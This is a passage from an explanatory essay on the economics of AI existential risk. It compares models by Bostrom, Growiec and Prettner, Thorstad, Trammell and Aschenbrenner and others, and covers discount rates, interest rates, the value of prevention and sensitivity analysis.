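| Curvature of 0.26 | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom's recommended wait is three to four years on every set of assumptions if safety work halves the risk every year, but ranges from zero to 29 years if safety improves by only 1% a year. His advice is therefore much more robust if safety research progresses quickly, but nobody has measured how fast it progresses.

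Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest soon after the first system capable of full deployment exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. When his model includes this burst of progress, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could push development into the military or into less cooperative countries.

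The best launch date also depends on ethical weights. Giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, years beyond about 70 add little to a life. That favours a much later launch, since the young could lose decades that matter in exchange for centuries of mostly little value. Bostrom rejects the view, arguing that it confuses age with the poor health and loneliness that often come with it.

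### Objections to Bostrom's model

Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves that analysis for later work. Haggstrom thinks this doesn't excuse the omission, because researchers are responsible for which half of an argument they publish first. In Bostrom's defence, voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But many people care about their descendants, and the model counts concern for others only if they are already alive.

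Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He expects that most would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, but he cites no survey that tests this. If he is right, most people's preferences imply a curvature far higher than 0.26.

His remaining objection is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing this. Changing the model's parameters cannot answer this objection, because a gamble can be good for people on average even if nobody has the right to take it for them.

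### A model that accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that even a small chance of extinction can be a reason not to build transformative AI. They use the same kind of utility function as Jones and call the curvature θ. In their main example, AI takes over economic decisions and raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30%, unless it is misaligned and kills everyone immediately. With a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk is 45% at θ = 1 but only 0.28% at θ = 1.5, the value they consider realistic.

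The fall is much steeper than in Jones's results, and curvature alone can't explain it. Jones adjusts ū so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption whatever γ is. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which makes a year of life extremely valuable once θ is above 1. The last column recalculates their example with Jones's value.

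| θ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk | With a value of six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At θ = 1.5, most of the disagreement with Jones therefore comes from the level of consumption at which utility reaches zero, an assumption readers could easily overlook. Valuing a year of life at 430 times annual consumption means people would give up more than four years' consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing one year of life, far more than their everyday choices about safety suggest.

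One could still defend a high value for humanity as a whole. Growiec and Prettner point out that people may tolerate risks to their own lives more readily than a risk to the species, because others survive an individual's death. Jones acknowledges that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although his model treats them as equal. But an analyst who wants to count extinction as an additional loss should give that loss its own number, so that readers can disagree with it.

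Growiec and Prettner also leave out the benefit of longer individual lives, which dominates Bostrom's model and raises the acceptable risk most in Jones's. Their 0.28% and Bostrom's 97% therefore reflect different benefits as well as different values.

Growiec and Prettner's figures for spending are large even at θ = 1. To avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction, people in the 30% growth scenario would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year forever. Growth would return consumption to its starting level after about seven years, but it would begin at an eighth of today's level, which many people could not survive. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Jones's much lower figures support the same conclusion for anyone who thinks the risk is around 1% and that spending can reduce it.

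### When the loss has no limit

In all these models, extinction is a finite loss. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in a 2009 paper on climate change that expected losses can become infinite if losses have no upper limit. His result, the dismal theorem, concerns *fat-tailed* risks, whose probability falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse. He argued that such tails arise naturally when people estimate the chance of extreme events from limited data.

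A simplified example shows why the sum can grow without limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls tenfold, a 0.1% chance that it falls a hundredfold, a 0.01% chance that it falls a thousandfold, and so on. With γ at 2, an extra dollar in these three cases is worth 100, 10,000 and 1 million times as much as today. Weighted by their probabilities, the cases add $1, $10 and $100 to the amount worth paying now to guarantee one extra dollar in the future. Each further case adds ten times more than the last, so the total is infinite. If each case were a thousand times less likely than the one before, the additions would shrink and the total would stay below $2.2.

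An analyst can make the fat-tailed total finite by assuming that consumption can't fall below some level, or that the loss of civilisation has a finite value. Ignoring falls of more than a thousandfold gives a total of about $112, while raising that limit to ten-thousandfold gives about $1,112. The result therefore depends on the limit chosen, and experience provides almost no evidence about where to set it.

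William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would give up nearly everything to avoid a tiny chance of extinction, for example from an asteroid, and no society does this. Nordhaus also argued that people can learn about a growing danger and change course before the worst happens. This possibility is less reassuring for a sudden AI takeover than for a climate that warms over decades.

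Nordhaus gives good reasons to reject an infinite willingness to pay, but they don't determine how large a finite one should be. Jones avoids infinite losses by giving death a utility of zero, as do Growiec and Prettner. This caps the loss at the value of the life people would otherwise have had. At a curvature of 1.5, raising that cap from 6 to 430 years' consumption per year of life lowers the acceptable risk from 16% to 0.28%.

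## What does the choice of discount rate do to the value of preventing catastrophe?

A finite loss can count for very little if it is far enough in the future. Leading climate economists have defended two discount rates that differ so much that a loss in 100 years counts about 53 times as much under one as under the other. Forecasts of AI-driven growth imply much higher rates. Applying those rates to the wrong kind of loss makes it seem trivial even when it is only ten years away.

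### The Ramsey rule

At a discount rate of 3%, £103 next year is worth £100 today, as *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains. Economists often set the rate with a formula from the mathematician Frank Ramsey, which takes three steps:

1. If consumption grows by a rate g, people will be richer next year, and an extra dollar will do them less good. With the curvature of utility at γ, it will do them about γ × g less good.
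2. Society may also care less about next year's wellbeing simply because it comes later. This yearly markdown is the *pure rate of time preference*, ρ.
3. An extra dollar next year is therefore worth less than one today by the sum of the two:

discount rate = ρ + γ × g

Future growth is an empirical matter, although nobody can observe it in advance. Pure time preference is an ethical choice when a government decides on behalf of people not yet born. Curvature is partly empirical, because economists can estimate it from how people save and take risks, and partly ethical, because it determines how much more a dollar matters to a poor generation than to a rich one.

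### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for immediate, deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus objected in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that this conclusion depended on a near-zero discount rate and would not hold at a more ordinary one.

Stern set pure time preference at 0.1% and curvature at 1, as John Quiggin noted in *Close to zero?* (2006). With growth of about 1.3%, this gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus's climate model used a pure time preference of 1.5% and a curvature of 2, which gives a rate of 5.5% with growth of about 2%. The middle rows of the table below combine Stern's values with Nordhaus's.

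| | Time preference | Curvature | Growth | Discount rate | Value today of $1 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 25 cents |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's time preference | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 6.3 cents |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's curvature and growth | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | 1.8 cents |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.5 cents |

Stern's time preference accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two rates, although critics concentrated on it. Quiggin complained in *Reviewing the Stern Review Again* (2006) that press coverage had confused a near-zero time preference with a near-zero discount rate.

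The case for a near-zero time preference is that a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever they live. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". The philosopher Derek Parfit compared distance in time to distance in space. He argued that if someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it injures a child a century later, the injury is as bad as one that happens today. Parfit accepted that future people may be richer and that predictions may fail, but thought an analyst should count those reasons to discount separately. Stern took a similar view and used a time preference of 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive.

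Nordhaus preferred parameters that match the returns people earn and demand. A dollar invested at 5.5% grows to about $211 in a century, compared with $4 at 1.4%. A society that puts its money into low-return climate projects could therefore leave its descendants poorer than if it had built factories. The argument is strong if somebody actually saves the proceeds for those descendants, but it fails for extinction, which leaves nobody to compensate. Market returns also come from the decisions of people now alive, who mostly save for their own lifetimes.

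The Cato Institute's *nordhaus vs stern* quotes an example Nordhaus used to test Stern's parameters. In it, a "wrinkle" in the climate will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. On Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying about $7 trillion today, or 15% of the world's yearly consumption, to remove the wrinkle. With curvature at 1, losing a fixed share of income counts the same however rich people become, so future losses are discounted only by Stern's 0.1% yearly rate of pure time preference. Half of the total comes from losses after about 2890. A rough calculation with Nordhaus's parameters gives only about $200 million. Nordhaus called Stern's result absurd, though one could reply that damage lasting thousands of years ought to add up to a lot.

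A reader who accepts Parfit's argument and treats all generations equally can still discount as heavily as Nordhaus, rather than at Stern's rate, if they care a great deal about inequality between generations. With 2% growth, a time preference of 0.1% and a curvature of 2.7 also give 5.5%.

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate but stressed how unsure economists are about the right one. That uncertainty raises the present value of distant benefits. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely, a dollar in 100 years is worth 12.7 cents today on average, which corresponds to a rate of 2.1%. Using the midpoint of the two rates gives only 3.4 cents.

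Experts as a group are now closer to Stern. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) found that more than three quarters of the experts surveyed would accept a rate of 2%, at which the dollar is worth 14 cents. An earlier version of the paper reports that over 200 experts took part and recommended rates from 0% to 10%, with a mean of 2.27%. Most did not simply apply the Ramsey rule, so their agreement on a rate hides disagreement about the reasons for it. Their agreement also doesn't carry over to AI, because 2% is reasonable only if growth stays roughly where it has been.

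### Discounting during an explosion

Growiec and Prettner expect that once machines can do all work, output could grow almost as fast as computing power, which they put at 20% to 30% a year. The table shows the present value of a dollar only ten years away under such growth, with pure time preference at 1%. Adding the terms of the Ramsey rule is accurate only for slow growth, so the figures compound them exactly.

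| Growth | Rate at γ = 1 | Value today of $1 in ten years | Rate at γ = 2 | Value today of $1 in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 74 cents | 5% | 61 cents |
| 20% | 21% | 15 cents | 45% | 2.4 cents |
| 30% | 31% | 6.6 cents | 71% | 0.5 cents |

At 30% growth and γ = 2, a dollar in ten years is worth as little today as a dollar in a hundred years is at Nordhaus's discount rate. An analyst who applied the higher rate to a catastrophe in the 2030s would conclude that the catastrophe hardly matters.

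Applying a discount rate to the loss of lives in a catastrophe is a mistake, because the rate compares one extra dollar in the future with one extra dollar today. After ten years of 30% annual growth, people would consume nearly 14 times as much as now and would barely notice losing a dollar, but they would still care about losing their lives.

The error can be large. Under Jones's utility formula with γ = 2, a year of life today is worth six years' consumption. A year of life ten years from now would provide about 15% more utility, and after discounting that utility at 1% a year, it is worth 6.3 years of today's consumption. An analyst who instead keeps the value at six years and discounts it at 71% a year gets about ten days of today's consumption.

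The 71% rate is correct for dollars. The error is to assume that people become much richer but the dollar value of their lives stays fixed. By then a year of life would be worth about 1,300 years of today's consumption, and discounting that figure at 71% gives 6.3 years again.

For extinction, comparing the total utility of the two futures, as Jones does, and discounting utility only for pure time preference is therefore safer. This also narrows the gap between Stern and Nordhaus. Over 100 years, a given loss of utility counts four times as much with Stern's time preference of 0.1% as with Nordhaus's 1.5%, whereas a dollar counts 53 times as much with Stern's full discount rate as with Nordhaus's.

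### What do interest rates reveal about AI?

Economists can also use the Ramsey rule in reverse, to infer investors' expectations from market interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that expecting either an AI boom or extinction would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or dead soon, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay higher rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because a boom could raise them while extinction would make shares worthless.

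Under simple assumptions, certain growth of 30% a year implies a real rate of 31%. In March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at only 2.75% in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He concluded that investors did not confidently expect 30% growth within the next few decades, but thought an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect from real rates.

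Investors could still think transformative AI has a substantial chance of arriving. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years and would yield 1% without AI. If AI has caused extinction or an enormous boom by then, the payment is worth almost nothing to investors. A 10% chance of either outcome raises the yield to only 1.4%, a 50% chance to 3.4%, and a 90% chance to 9.1%. The yield can stay low because investors value the bond mainly for the futures in which neither happens.

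*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that the actual yield was around 3% by August 2026. On this calculation, a 3% yield implies a 44% chance if the yield without AI would be 1%, but only 14% if it would be 2.5%. Nobody can observe the yield without AI, so it has to be assumed, and the assumed value largely determines the answer.

Economists also disagree about whether growth raises real rates. Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) cites a 2016 study by Hamilton and others as evidence that the link may not hold. Chow and colleagues respond that older studies often estimated expected inflation from past inflation. They instead used inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries, and found that one extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with real rates about half a point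 higher. But expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in real rates, usually far less, and their data include nothing resembling an AI boom.

The theory also has exceptions, several of which Chow and colleagues list. If growth becomes more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates by about ½γ² times the variance of growth. At γ = 2, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would lower the rate by 8 percentage points. Rates might also stay low if people care mainly about being richer than others, or if new products keep extra money valuable. The last two exceptions apply only to a boom, so the fear of extinction would still push rates up.

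Who receives the gains may matter even more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Caleb Maresca, 2025) assumes that wealthier households will control more of the AI labour, so people compete to build up wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates substantially. A later Maresca model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), has different kinds of investors, and its risk-free rate falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. If the gains go mainly to people who own shares, those who hold safe bonds may save more because they expect to become poorer.

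So far, bonds have responded to AI news in the opposite way from what the simple argument predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that moved forecasts of general AI earlier. In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which growth expectations rise, including Maresca's, but cannot tell which explanation is right.

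The recent rise in real rates also doesn't show that investors now expect an explosion. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) estimates that the long-run real rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI news, so the rise must have happened at other times. Investors whom Robertson interviewed attributed higher yields largely to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for 2025. Such borrowing can raise rates even if bond buyers expect little from AI.

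Interest rates are good evidence that markets aren't confidently forecasting explosive growth, but poor evidence about less extreme forecasts. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider 4% to 5% growth a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, a rate in the range that Halperin thought would be hard to detect.

### The value of prevention to people now alive

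A case for preventing catastrophe need not rely on a low discount rate or on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit method that the US government already uses for matters such as road safety. They consider a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion:

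1. They assume that the programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
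4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end, leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Cautious value | Alternative | Benefit with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion |
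| Value of a life | $7 million | $11.8 million | $1.1 trillion |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% | $945 billion |

With all three alternatives, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. The discount rate has the smallest effect because the benefits are only ten years away. If only people now alive are counted, the programme at least breaks even at any rate up to nearly 10%. A 31% rate, caused by an AI boom, would cut the benefit for all Americans to about $83 billion, but that calculation repeats the mistake of holding the value of a life fixed while incomes rise rapidly.

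The assumed reduction in risk matters most and has the weakest evidence. Shulman and Thornley defend a reduction of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine 1,000 worlds like this one and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, which imply a 1.85% risk over the decade, so the programme has to remove only about a twentieth of it. The argument probably fails for someone who thinks the risk is a tenth as large, because they would have to believe that the same programme removes more than half of it.

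The calculation also combines pandemic measures, which account for most of the cost, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The benefits to Americans now alive would alone cover the cost of the AI spending if it had about a 1 in 52,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe during the decade. That threshold is low, but meeting it still depends on funding work that makes AI safer.

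## How much depends on what happens after this century?

Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention works without counting future generations. Estimates of the value of prevention that do count them can be thousands of times higher, because extinction would also prevent every later life. How much higher depends largely on how dangerous later centuries are. If extinction risk stays the same forever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later century, the same cut is worth 200 centuries.

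### When the risk never falls

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same extinction risk, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, and there is no pure time preference. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

This is 4v if the risk is 20% per century and 999v if it is 0.1%. Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged:

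1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which add up to v/r.
3. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or f × v.

The risk cancels out because, when r is high, a given proportional cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but humanity has a shorter future to save. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% is worth 0.1v, and so is cutting it from 0.1% to 0.09%. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth 0.05v at a risk of 20% and 0.5v at a risk of 2%.

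If 10 billion people live in each century, 0.1v is equivalent to a billion lives, so prevention is still important in Thorstad's model. But the model undermines the claim that even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs almost anything else. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth a hundredth of one life, and lifting a few people out of poverty could easily do more good.

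Thorstad also tries more generous versions of the model. The table shows the gain from a 10% cut.

| Change to the model | Gain if risk is 20% per century | Gain if risk is 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| The cut applies to every century | 0.56v | 56v |
| Each century's value grows in proportion to time | 0.5v | 50v |
| Each century's value grows with the square of time | 4.5v | 49,950v |

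In all three variants, people who think the risk is high should value the cut less than people who think it is low.

### When the danger passes

Many people who think today's risk is high also expect it to be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they learn to destroy themselves and before they learn to prevent it. Suppose the risk falls to a lower level, r_L, after this century and stays there. Surviving this century is then worth v/r_L instead of v/r, so the gain becomes

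f × r × v/r_L

With f at 10%, r at 20% and r_L at 0.01%, the gain is 200v, or 2,000 times the gain in the simple model. In this model, a higher risk today makes prevention more valuable, as most people would expect.

The danger also has to pass soon. The next table uses the formula that *High risk, low reward* gives for a perilous period of any length, again with a 10% cut in a 20% risk.

| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
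|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching safety, so making this century safer has little benefit beyond this century. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the benefit can still be 270 times what the simple model gives.

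### Will the risk fall?

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. People usually think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Something would have to make the world 2,000 times safer despite that technology.

Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for example by growing more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting all countries into a single actor would make extinction matter to policymakers at most 20 times as much as it already does in those countries. This comparison is loose, because 20 times the motivation need not reduce the risk to a twentieth, but it shows that Ord's argument leaves a lot unexplained.

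Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 from any cause. An engineered disease or a hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. Settlements light years apart would have more warning, but humanity won't have them for many millennia, and by then the gain will have almost disappeared.

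AI might end the danger by managing the other risks. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. That is a serious gap, since many people who expect a catastrophe this century expect AI to cause it. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that AI may be a *transition risk*, which humanity faces once while developing the technology, instead of a *state risk*, which continues for as long as the technology exists. A benign AI with a permanent advantage over its rivals might also suppress other dangers for good. The post suggests a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that the figure was a subjective judgement and that 0.5% seemed too low.

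If p is the chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and it otherwise stays at 20%, then

gain = p × 200v + (1 − p) × 0.1v

This gives 1.1v if p is 0.5%, 10v if it is 5% and 100v if it is 50%. Even the lowest of these is 11 times the gain in the simple model. To restore his original result, Thorstad would therefore have to show that the chance of lasting safety is well below 1 in 2,000, and refuting the arguments for a time of perils is not enough to show that.

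Uncertainty about the annual risk has a similar effect even if the risk is constant, as it does with discount rates. Stern's allowance for extinction, 0.1% a year, implies a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought 0.1% was at least ten times too high. If the risk is 0.01% a year, the chance is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances, which gives about 18%.

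Thorstad prefers to resist such arguments gradually, by combining several considerations that might not be decisive alone. Some concern how many people there will be to save.

### Recalculating a published estimate

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies its criticisms to published figures, including a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of 10 billion, which makes 10¹⁶ years of life. In the highest-risk version of their model, the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.5% to 2% per century. At 2%, the programme saves 0.02 × 0.01 × 10¹⁶, or 2 trillion, years of life, at about 13 cents each.

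Thorstad objects that preventing a biological catastrophe is worth less if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. At a total risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, not 10,000. He also argues that a programme today is unlikely to make people safer in the distant future.

| Assumptions | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Humanity lasts a million years | $0.13 to $0.50 |
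| Total extinction risk is 20% every century | $50 to $200 |
| The same, but the programme lowers biological risk only this century | $250 to $1,000 |

(The published version of the first range ends at $5, but the inputs give 50 cents.) Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the programme goes from far better than those charities to somewhat worse. In the versions with lower biological risk, the cost rises to at least $35,000. But if total risk is 1% per century instead of 20%, the cost in the table's last row falls to $50 or less, and the programme is better than the charities again.

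In the online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord agreed that lasting high risk greatly lowers the value of prevention, as he had said in his own book, but he said this only reduced the value from "overwhelming" to "large". He denied that Millett and Snyder-Beattie had made a mistake. A million years is typical for a species, and Ord thought it more contentious to assume that the risk would stay high. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years. A 1 in 400 chance that humanity lasts that long would by itself give an expected future of 1.25 million years, more than the original estimate assumed.

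They also disagreed about Nick Bostrom's argument that, if the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives over a billion years, lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Thorstad pointed out that even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Ord answered that there only has to be some chance, perhaps one in a million, that the world becomes that safe for reasons other than the intervention.

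Ord's answer supports Bostrom's method better than it supports his figure of 100 million lives. A one in a million chance of a future with 10¹⁶ lives is worth 10 billion lives in expectation, and Bostrom's reduction in risk would then save 100 of them. To reach 100 million, one has to think lasting safety is likely or the future could be much larger. Ord thought the chance of lasting safety was much higher than one in a million. He also suggested a different objection, that most of the expected value in such estimates comes from a few unlikely but enormous futures, and that people might reasonably refuse to base decisions on those.

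### How many lives, and do they count?

Estimates of the number of future lives vary even more than estimates of later risk. Thorstad quotes figures from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that range from 10¹⁴ lives if humanity stays on Earth to 10³⁶ if it fills the Milky Way. These figures depend on how many people a region could support, whereas demographers try to predict how many children people will have. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

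Such a decline would largely cancel the effect of a time of perils. Even if all risk disappeared after this century, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would save at most 2% of 30 billion lives, or 600 million. If every century instead had 10 billion people, the earlier figure of 200v would be 2 trillion lives. Ord accepted that estimates should include permanent population decline but thought doing so would hardly change the expected value. He is right on these figures unless decline is nearly certain, since a 10% chance of a stable population would still add 200 billion lives to the expected value.

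Models in which people settle space still depend on assumptions about how the settlers behave. A model by Christian Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on global health. If settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, prevention is better as long as extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad instead assumes that settlers spend 1,000 years developing each planet before moving to the next star, about five light years away, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%. Digital minds could raise the threshold, because their designers could make them want to multiply.

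The value of a century, v, also depends on how good people's lives are. Doubling the average quality of life doubles the gain from prevention. If future lives were bad on balance, v would be negative and survival would be a loss under the formula.

Thorstad's calculations assume that creating a happy person is as valuable as giving an existing person the same amount of happiness. A rival view, neutrality, holds that creating happy people is not a benefit. On that view, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, still saves an expected 160 million of the 8 billion people now alive, whatever happens in later centuries. This benefit is proportional to today's risk, so pessimism about that risk strengthens the case for prevention even if there is no time of perils.

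People who are unsure about neutrality can't ignore the future so easily. If future lives count for only 1% as much as present ones, the 2 trillion future lives still count as much as 20 billion present lives, over 100 times the number saved among people now alive.

### Deriving the later risk

Thorstad's formula needs a value for later risk, and nobody can measure it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead calculate how risk would change if a planner kept choosing the best balance between consumption and safety. In their model,

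yearly risk = δ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they consume. The rest pays for safety, including the cost of banning dangerous products. δ, α and β are constants.

At first the planner leaves x at 1, and risk rises with technology. But richer people accept less risk, as in Jones's models, so the planner later gives up a growing share of consumption and risk eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. In the long run, risk falls each year by

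g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology and γ is the curvature of utility. If γ is above 1, risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of never destroying itself. If γ is 1 or less, risk falls too slowly or levels off, and extinction is certain eventually.

With g at 2%, α at 1 and β at 2, risk eventually halves about every 730 years if γ is 1.1, every 170 years if it is 1.5, and every 100 years if it is 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the case where γ is 1.5 and today's risk is 0.1% a year, the same as Stern's figure. In their simulation, risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of never causing its own extinction. If the risk stayed at 0.1% forever, that chance would be zero. The 65% is only an illustration, because they chose some of the settings to make the curve easy to see.

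Faster growth lowers total risk in this model because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and gets rich enough to pay for safety sooner. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanent stagnation makes extinction certain, because even a small yearly risk is eventually fatal if it never falls. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a newer version of the paper, finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and may be high. Society has to choose between growth and survival only above that rate.

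The model replaces an assumption about later risk with assumptions about γ, α and β. Trammell and Aschenbrenner require β to be greater than α, which means society can use better technology to lower the risk without reducing consumption below its current level. In his criticism of an earlier version of the model, Thorstad questioned whether safety spending works this well. His example was technology for deflecting asteroids, which somebody could also use to steer one towards Earth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their new model withstands his criticism. They point out that if β were not greater than α, humanity could survive only by cutting consumption towards zero, so the speed of growth would make no difference.

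The assumption of a single planner is harder to defend. Discussing the earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that it treats safety policy as one decision by the whole world. Real countries have reason to leave the cost of safety to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result, and give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of how fast technology advances. In that example, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving if technology grows with the square root of time, and no chance if it grows with time to the power 1.5.

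Their result is also weaker if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, as it may with AI. If each new technology carries a fixed one-off risk, developing it sooner doesn't change the total risk, and stopping before the most dangerous ones is the safest course. Faster development can still lower the total risk if it leads the planner to spend more on safety, but it can raise the total if running several dangerous experiments at once is much riskier than running them one at a time.

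## How can one find out which assumptions matter?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, whether faster growth makes humanity safer depends on a few constants that nobody has measured. Sensitivity analysis shows how much a model's result depends on each assumption. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues) distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is without tracing the uncertainty to its sources. A forecaster who publishes a wide range of dates has done an uncertainty analysis, but readers still can't tell which assumptions account for most of the range.

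### One input at a time

The most familiar method is to change one input at a time to a low and then a high value, keep the others at their best guesses, and record the results. A *tornado chart* shows the results as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top.

In the two-parameter timeline formula, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude closes in 16 years if growth is 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. Suppose the gap could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction and the growth rate by a factor of 2.

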